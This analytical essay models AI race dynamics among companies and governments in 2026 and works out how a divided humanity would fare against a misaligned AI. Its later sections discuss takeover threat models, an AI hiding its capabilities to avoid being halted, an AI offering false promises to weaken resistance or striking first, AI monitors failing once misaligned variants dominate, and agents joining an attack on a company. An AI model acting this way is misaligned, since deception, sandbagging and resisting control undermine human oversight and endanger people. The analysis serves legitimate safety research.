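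How much a country stands to lose also depends on who its rival is. In the discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, one comment argues that a human rival is unlikely to wipe out its opponents, and that most of their values would survive if the winner shared them. Another comment predicts that the winner's political enemies would fare very badly in the short term. This could matter more to the leaders who make the decisions than to the people they lead, because the leaders are the most likely targets.

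### Private gains and shared danger

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the common view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, using a model of two sides that can each build superintelligence or hold back. On that view, each developer would rather nobody built superintelligence than have everyone race to build it, but each does better by building it regardless of what the others do.

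If neither side builds AI, each gets 0. If the first side to build it keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. The first side loses control with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to be first.

When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD. Holding back is therefore better if

q > W/(W + D).

If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to build if the other builds. If the rival builds anyway, a side that holds back faces the same risk of extinction and gives up its chance of winning.

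The post concludes that an agreement not to build is possible at much lower risk than sceptics claim. One sceptic, Hunter Ash, thinks a country would hold back only if it put the risk well above 50%. In the model, this holds only for a country that would gain at least as much from winning as it would lose from extinction. The post adds that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

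The post also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. A worse loss does, however, make an agreement harder to trust. Assuming extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the table shows how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

| Risk of losing control, q | If losing is as bad as winning is good | If losing is three times as bad |
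| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 40% | 17% | 29% |

So when the risk is just above the threshold, a stag hunt can be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries might both want an agreement but build anyway, because neither is 90% sure that the other will refrain.

### When rivals take risks in small steps

In the model where each country either builds or holds back, a country that breaks an agreement creates the whole danger at once. Real developers can also relax their precautions gradually. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) analyses rivals who each choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that harms all the rivals equally. The risk depends only on the rival with the loosest restrictions.

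Any competitor more careful than the least careful one therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all are equally careless. Each then considers whether to loosen its restrictions a little further, which would add slightly to the danger but might greatly improve its chance of winning.

The size of the effect depends on r, the power to which the contest formula raises each side's strength. Someone whose technology is 10% stronger than a single rival's wins 57% of the time if r is 3 and 95% of the time if r is 30. The next table gives the lowest equilibrium risk of catastrophe, assuming that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good and that the risk rises in proportion to the technology's strength.

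| Number of rivals | Risk of catastrophe, r = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, r = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 5% | 38% |
| 10 | 3% | 34% |

Two rivals who faced a 42% risk would both be better off if they chose a completely safe technology, because each would still win half the time. But neither can rely on the other to keep using the safe technology. A developer with no rivals would take no risk in this model, because it would have nobody to beat.

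Two rivals are the worst case because each has a good chance of winning, so a small advantage is worth a lot. In the table, extra rivals reduce the risk less than Polborn reports, because his formula only rules out gains from loosening restrictions very slightly. With ten rivals and an r of 30, it gives a risk of 21%. At that level, a developer that made its technology 10% stronger would raise its chance of winning, if there were no catastrophe, from 10% to 66%. The risk of catastrophe would rise only from 21% to 23%, so the developer would do it.

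The equilibrium also depends entirely on the rival who most wants to win. With an r of 30, the risk would be 7% if both rivals thought a catastrophe was a hundred times as bad as winning was good. If one of them thought it was only ten times as bad, the risk would be 42%, because the more cautious rival would match the other's carelessness rather than fall behind.

Polborn concludes that rivals may need regulation or some other way to coordinate. He assumes that a more powerful technology is always more dangerous, which leaves out safety research that lowers the danger without reducing the power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will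 turn out well if everyone does their job. Polborn's model gives a reason to doubt that claim, because competition can push even careful people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

### What AI companies did in 2026

If companies take risks only because their rivals do, they should want rules that bind everyone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for help with such rules by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

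Amodei called for slower development on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. Companies in a stag hunt would behave this way, since each would rather hold back if the others did too. But a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that nobody has yet imposed.

Anthropic later acted without waiting for the others. In November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls this a substantial delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the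 frontier to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

A company that gives up part of its lead while its rivals carry on shows concern about the shared danger more convincingly than one that signs a statement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's delay, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic had at least already warned investors that restraint carried a private disadvantage, since its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

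OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's November essay by proposing an adjustable limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may be. They also said that without common safety rules, more careful companies would lose to reckless ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A private agreement between competitors might be illegal, because the law could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies may slow down together.

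The companies may also have commercial reasons for their positions. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown would suit AI companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that protects it from competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. None of this proves that anyone is insincere, but a call for restraint that would also save a company money is weak evidence that it values survival more than profit.

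### What governments did in 2026

The US government was less willing to slow down. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the country would not put on the brakes. Later that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that believed its rivals would ignore it would still have the same reason to race.

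In the same month, the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which describe the arrangement in nearly the same words. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they would still compete.

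One would expect this from governments that see both a shared danger and a separate prize. A warning about an AI that has escaped control helps both countries without weakening either one's position in the race. The September announcements contained no limit on development, and such a limit could make one country lose its lead.

Still, their conduct fits several beliefs. In the model of building or holding back, a government may build because it thinks the risk is low, because it greatly values winning, or because it wants both sides to stop but expects the other to continue. Trump's comments about leadership are evidence that he values the private prize, but not of what he would do if he thought AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone.

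Amodei's position is easier to interpret because he has given his reasons. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore cares who wins as well as whether people survive. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

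Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. So he and Amodei both care who wins the race, and much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe.

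They may also be overestimating how much the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from US models and methods. If US companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The United States would then keep more of its lead than people usually assume, so it would have less private reason to accept the shared danger.

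## What the models imply for a human coalition against misaligned AI

The companies and governments now competing over AI could end up on the same side of a contest against a misaligned AI. Suppose everyone lives if the human side wins and everyone dies if it loses, so that survival is a universal public good. We can then use the contest models to calculate how humanity's chance of winning depends on its numbers and on how many separate bodies make its decisions. The calculations below are illustrations, not published results, and they aren't forecasts because nobody knows how effective such an AI would be.

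### Humanity against one AI

There are N people in K equal blocs. Each bloc, such as a country or an alliance, decides as one body how much effort to make, and counts only its own members' gains. Esteban and Ray leave out free riding between groups, but here it is the main problem, because each bloc survives if the others do enough.

Survival is worth v_H to each person, and victory is worth v_A to the AI. A unit of the AI's effort achieves b times as much as a unit of a person's. That effort might be computing time that the AI could have used for something else. The model assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, as Mohseni (2026) says of a related model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

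If each person supplies a units and the AI supplies e, the total is A = Na + be, and humanity's chance is p = Na/A. Both sides have the same cost elasticity α. Each bloc has N/K members, so it raises their effort until

(1/A)(1 − p)(N/K)v_H = aᵅ.

The AI raises its own effort until

(b/A)p·v_A = eᵅ.

Dividing one equation by the other, and using the fact that p/(1 − p) equals Na/be, gives humanity's odds:

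p/(1 − p) = (N/b) × [v_H/(v_A K)]^(1/(1+α)).

K is 1 if humanity acts as one and N if everyone decides alone. With quadratic costs and equal stakes, a united humanity of eight billion has even odds when b is also eight billion, meaning that one unit of the AI's effort achieves as much as one unit from every person alive.

### The cost of splitting into blocs

Splitting humanity into K blocs divides its odds by K^(1/(1+α)), which is the square root of K when costs are quadratic. The table starts from even odds for a united humanity. The last column gives the cost of each person's effort as a percentage of what survival is worth to her.

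| Who decides | Humanity's chance | Cost of effort per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity as one body | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 equal blocs | 33% | 2.8% |
| 100 equal blocs | 9% | 0.04% |
| 8 billion individuals | 0.001% | Almost nothing |

If humanity is split into 100 blocs, each bloc counts only a hundredth of the benefit its effort brings to humanity, so total human effort is 94% lower than if humanity were united. The AI also puts in less effort because its opponent is weaker, but its effort falls by only a little over 40%.

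The loss is smaller when costs rise more steeply. With 100 blocs, humanity's chance is about 1% if costs are linear and 18% if α is 2.

Real blocs differ in size, and one large bloc can make up for many small ones. Suppose half of humanity forms one bloc and the rest form 50 blocs of 1% each. With quadratic costs, the large bloc supplies 98% of the effort, and humanity's chance of winning is 34%, about the same as with four equal blocs.

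If one coalition acts as a single body and outsiders do nothing, its odds are its share of humanity multiplied by the odds of a united humanity, whatever the cost curve. If a united humanity would have a 50% chance, a coalition of 90% would have a 47% chance, and a coalition of half would have 33%. With quadratic costs, a single coalition of a tenth of humanity would be as strong as all of humanity split into 100 equal blocs.

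But small countries would have a selfish reason to leave a coalition that included everyone. If a country with 1% of the world's people left, humanity's chance of survival would fall only from 50% to 49.75%, and the country's citizens would avoid nearly all of the 12.5% cost. Even a bloc with a third of the world's people would gain by leaving, so the coalition would need some way to hold large members to their promises too. A bloc with half the world's people would lose by leaving, because its departure would weaken the defence too much.

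If each of the 100 blocs cared even a tenth as much about an outsider's survival as about a member's, humanity's chance would rise from 9% to 25%.

All these figures hold only if a bloc can direct its members. If people decide for themselves, each person counts only her own survival, however many blocs there are, so the last row of the table applies in every case.

### Adding strength without reaching full strength

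When a prize is public, extra members don't weaken a coalition. That doesn't mean the coalition comes anywhere near its potential.

With quadratic costs, doubling the number of people doubles a united humanity's odds of winning. If each person decides alone how much to contribute, doubling the number raises the odds by only 41%. The advantage of uniting therefore grows with the square root of the number of people. A united group of a thousand has about 32 times the odds of a thousand people deciding alone, and for eight billion people the ratio is about 89,000.

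If survival were instead a private prize, such as a fixed number of places in a shelter, adding people who decide alone would leave the odds unchanged when costs are quadratic and reduce them when costs rise more slowly. Because survival is a public prize, that disadvantage disappears, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to count other people's lives.

How much organisation matters also depends on the AI's strength. Suppose that b is only one million and the stakes are equal. A united humanity would have odds of 8,000 to 1 in its favour, and even 200 blocs would win 99.8% of the time, but eight billion people each deciding alone would win only 8% of the time. Humanity could therefore be divided among countries and still expect to beat a weaker AI, but it could not rely on individual volunteers.

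### If people believe the AI would spare them

Suppose the AI offers to spare everyone if it wins, and people think there is a probability q that it would. Defeat is then worth q × v_H to each of them instead of nothing. What they gain from a human victory falls to (1 − q)v_H, which multiplies humanity's odds by

(1 − q)^(1/(1+α)).

With quadratic costs, a q of 0.75 halves the odds, so an even chance of winning falls to 33%. A q of 0.1 lowers an even chance only to 49%. The promise can have this effect even if the AI doesn't keep it, because the effect depends on what people believe during the contest.

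If people believe an offer, it has the same effect as dividing humanity into 1/(1 − q) blocs. A q of 0.75 is therefore as damaging as a split into four blocs. If humanity is also split into four, its chance of winning falls to 20%.

The AI could instead promise to spare people only if they stopped resisting. A united humanity with even odds can expect 37.5% of the value of survival from fighting, after subtracting its effort. If stopping meant certain defeat, humanity would do better to stop if it thought the AI was more than 37.5% likely to keep its promise. If humanity were divided into 100 blocs, people could expect only about 9% from fighting, so an offer to all of them would look better than resistance even if they thought it was 90% likely to be a lie.

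### If AI labour can be copied at a constant cost

The odds formula assumes that both sides find each further unit of effort harder to supply than the one before. That may be wrong for an AI, because it can add labour by running more copies of itself, whereas a person who works longer gets tired. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that even an AI less intelligent than a human could clone itself instantly and work 24 hours a day.

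If each unit of the AI's output costs it a constant c, the formula no longer holds. With quadratic costs on the human side, the equilibrium instead satisfies

p³/(1 − p) = (cN)²v_H/(v_A²K).

The next table again starts from even odds for a united humanity and shows its chance after one change.

| Change | Rising costs on both sides | Constant costs for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity splits into 4 blocs | 33% | 34% |
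| Humanity splits into 100 blocs | 9% | 13% |
| AI effort becomes 10 times as productive | 9% | 13% |
| Victory becomes worth 100 times as much to the AI | 9% | 3% |

Constant costs don't make every change worse for humanity. Against a weaker or more divided opponent, an AI with constant costs cuts its effort more sharply than one with rising costs, because each unit it cuts saves as much as the last. Constant costs are dangerous when the AI has a great deal to gain, because they let its effort grow in step with the prize, where rising costs would limit it.

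In practice, an AI can copy itself easily only while it has computers to run the copies on. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith's point that the total amount of AI is limited, though Smith adds that this could change if energy can be turned into more computing. Once an AI had filled the available data centres, adding more copies would become much harder.

An AI may also have reason not to expand its abilities. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that wants only to make paperclips. That AI may refrain from developing more power because it would have the same problem controlling the result that humans have controlling AI. This concern applies more to building stronger systems than to running identical copies.

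Humans could also use AI labour. If both sides could buy it at the same constant price, human fatigue would no longer limit humanity's effort, but disunity would do more harm. Humanity's odds of winning would be divided by K, the number of blocs, so a split into four blocs would reduce an even chance to 20%, and a split into 100 would reduce it to about 1%. This assumes that the AI systems humans used would stay loyal to them.

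### If a few organisations have to defend everyone

Most people may have no useful way to resist an AI. Resistance might depend on a few laboratories that understand the system or on governments that can shut down data centres.

Suppose that only n people can do useful work, and that whoever directs them counts the survival of M people. With quadratic costs, humanity's odds are those of a fully united humanity multiplied by

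√(n/N) × √(M/N).

If one person in a hundred can do useful work and the director counts everyone's survival, the defence's chance of success falls from 50% to 9%. If the director is a government that counts only its own citizens, who are 4% of the world's people, the chance falls further, to 2%. Everyone else wants the defence to succeed but adds nothing unless they can pay for equipment, train more specialists or persuade the government to count their lives.

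On the other hand, a few governments can negotiate more easily than two hundred can. If one team's discovery would be enough to protect everyone, the number of people working matters less than whether the best team has what it needs. The formula would then be the wrong model, because protection would not depend on the sum of everyone's efforts.

Relying on a few defenders also means the AI needs to convince fewer people. If the directors thought an offer was 75% likely to protect everyone they counted, the offer would halve humanity's odds, even if nobody else believed it.

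In one computed example from Mohseni's model, a small group controls something that the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans, that group remains better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent of humans. The rest of the population becomes worse off much earlier unless the AI cares about humans. So the people best placed to stop an AI may be among the last to suffer from it.

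### If the contest ends before most people can act

The model assumes that both sides choose their effort at the same time and that N includes everyone. In a fast conflict, N would include only the people who could act in time. If 1% of humanity responded as a single actor but valued only its own members' survival, an even chance of winning would fall to 1%.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* notes that AI systems might make decisions in nanoseconds. Human institutions are much slower. Salib and Goldstein argue that societies can coordinate on new laws, but that doing so takes a lot of time and resources, so new laws are unlikely to appear spontaneously when people need them. In a fast conflict, the effort that matters is the work people did beforehand, such as training specialists or agreeing on who may order a shutdown.

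People can prepare early only if they know that a contest is coming, and Mohseni shows why they might not. If humans would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised how capable it was, the AI benefits from hiding its abilities, provided that it gives up little by doing so and tests are unlikely to catch it. This holds even for an AI aligned with human interests, as long as it values continuing to operate, so concealment does not prove bad intentions.

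Goldstein adds that people may be overconfident. Those who think AI systems will always be docile may put their chance of victory at 100%. In the contest model, overconfidence reduces effort. A united humanity that believed it had a 99% chance would supply a fifth of the effort it would at even odds. If the odds were really even, and the AI put in as much effort as it would against a well-informed opponent, humanity's chance would fall to 17%.

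Goldstein also explains why a conflict might start early. If an AI is gaining power, people may not trust it to keep to the current terms once it is stronger, so they may attack while they still can. The AI may anticipate this and strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, because gradual changes leave more time to renegotiate.

### If the AI side is many agents

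An AI side made up of many systems could have its own free riders. If it consisted of J equal groups, each counting only its own members' gains, humanity's odds would rise by a factor of J^(1/(1+α)). Four such groups against four human blocs would restore the original even odds.

But AI systems may be harder to divide than humans. Salib and Goldstein argue that if millions of copies of an AI have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. A copy whose only goal is the one it shares with the others has no separate interest to protect, whereas a person who works for humanity's survival gives up some of her own time and comfort.

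Existing AI agents do not always act together. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents using an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. If only half of the misaligned AIs took part in a contest against a united humanity, and that half counted only its own gains, humanity's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 67%.

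The number of agents on the AI side might also grow. In another part of Mohseni's model, aligned AI variants leave a share of resources to humans, misaligned variants keep everything, and variants spread in proportion to what they keep. Suppose the aligned variants leave humans 20%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants spread. If monitors confiscate 50% instead, the expected penalty rises to 25%, and the misaligned variants die out.

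If the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, the success of monitoring depends on how many are already misaligned. In Mohseni's formula, a 50% penalty and an 80% detection rate among aligned monitors would contain the misaligned variants as long as they made up less than half of the population. Above half, there would be too few aligned monitors, and the misaligned variants would take over.

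Several AI systems with different goals might also fight one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (2023), in *The Polarity Problem*, suggest that humanity could keep some influence in such a world by joining a coalition, as small countries do. But they warn that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems. The contest model leaves out both possibilities because it includes only one AI.

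### How published models compare

Other writers have applied contest models to AI, but usually to races between humans. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse an all-pay contest, in which contestants don't get their effort back, among developers who might produce an unfriendly AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries. The leader's chance of winning when both pause is

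1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A lead equal to σ gives it a 73% chance. In this formula, the difference between the two sides matters rather than their ratio, so even a country with no capability at all would have some chance. In both models, AI is what the contestants are trying to build rather than one of the contestants.

Models of conflict between humans and AI mostly treat humanity as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this as a simplification borrowed from models of war between states, but it excludes the possibility that some humans leave the fighting to others.

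They also limit their model to AI systems of moderate power. Humans could reliably control weaker systems, and stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity. In the bloc model, though, the same AI can be too weak to threaten humanity or strong enough to overpower it, depending on how people organise. The AI with a b of one million has almost no chance against a united humanity, but it beats eight billion individuals 92% of the time.

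Organisation may also affect whether a conflict happens. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that weighs the risk of being shut down by humans against a fixed cost of confronting them. In the contest model, that cost depends on how united humans are. If effort costs are quadratic and the AI is evenly matched with a united humanity, its expected payoff from conflict, net of effort costs, is 37.5% of the full prize. If humanity were split into 100 blocs, the payoff would be 87%. An AI that valued peace at half the prize would therefore attack only if humanity were divided.

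Goldstein's bargaining model shows how division among humans could also worsen the terms of peace for them. Humans and AI either fight or agree to split a stock of resources, and war destroys some of it. If war destroys 20% and humans have a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 40% of the original stock to them, so they will reject any smaller share. Goldstein takes the chance of winning as given, but it can be calculated from the bloc model. With 4 blocs, humans would accept anything above 27%, and with 100 blocs, anything above 7%. This assumes that the two sides agree on the odds and trust each other to keep the bargain, which Goldstein thinks unlikely.

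Mohseni's model also implies that peace with an AI that doesn't care about humans can leave them better off than before AI only if the share of resources they need for that is less than the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation plus the fraction that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. Suppose these fractions are 30% and 10%, and that AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands. Humans then need about 25% of the resources, which is less than 40%, so a good agreement is possible, though not guaranteed. If the AI stopped needing humans, only the 10% would remain, and the AI would not accept any agreement that left them better off than before.

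In this model, having more people can make humans worse off. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. Although another country's help never harms the rest in the contest for survival, another willing supplier of chips or electricity weakens all the countries competing to supply an AI. Mohseni notes that a coalition controlling the supply jointly could avoid this undercutting, but any member could defect and sell to the AI on its own.
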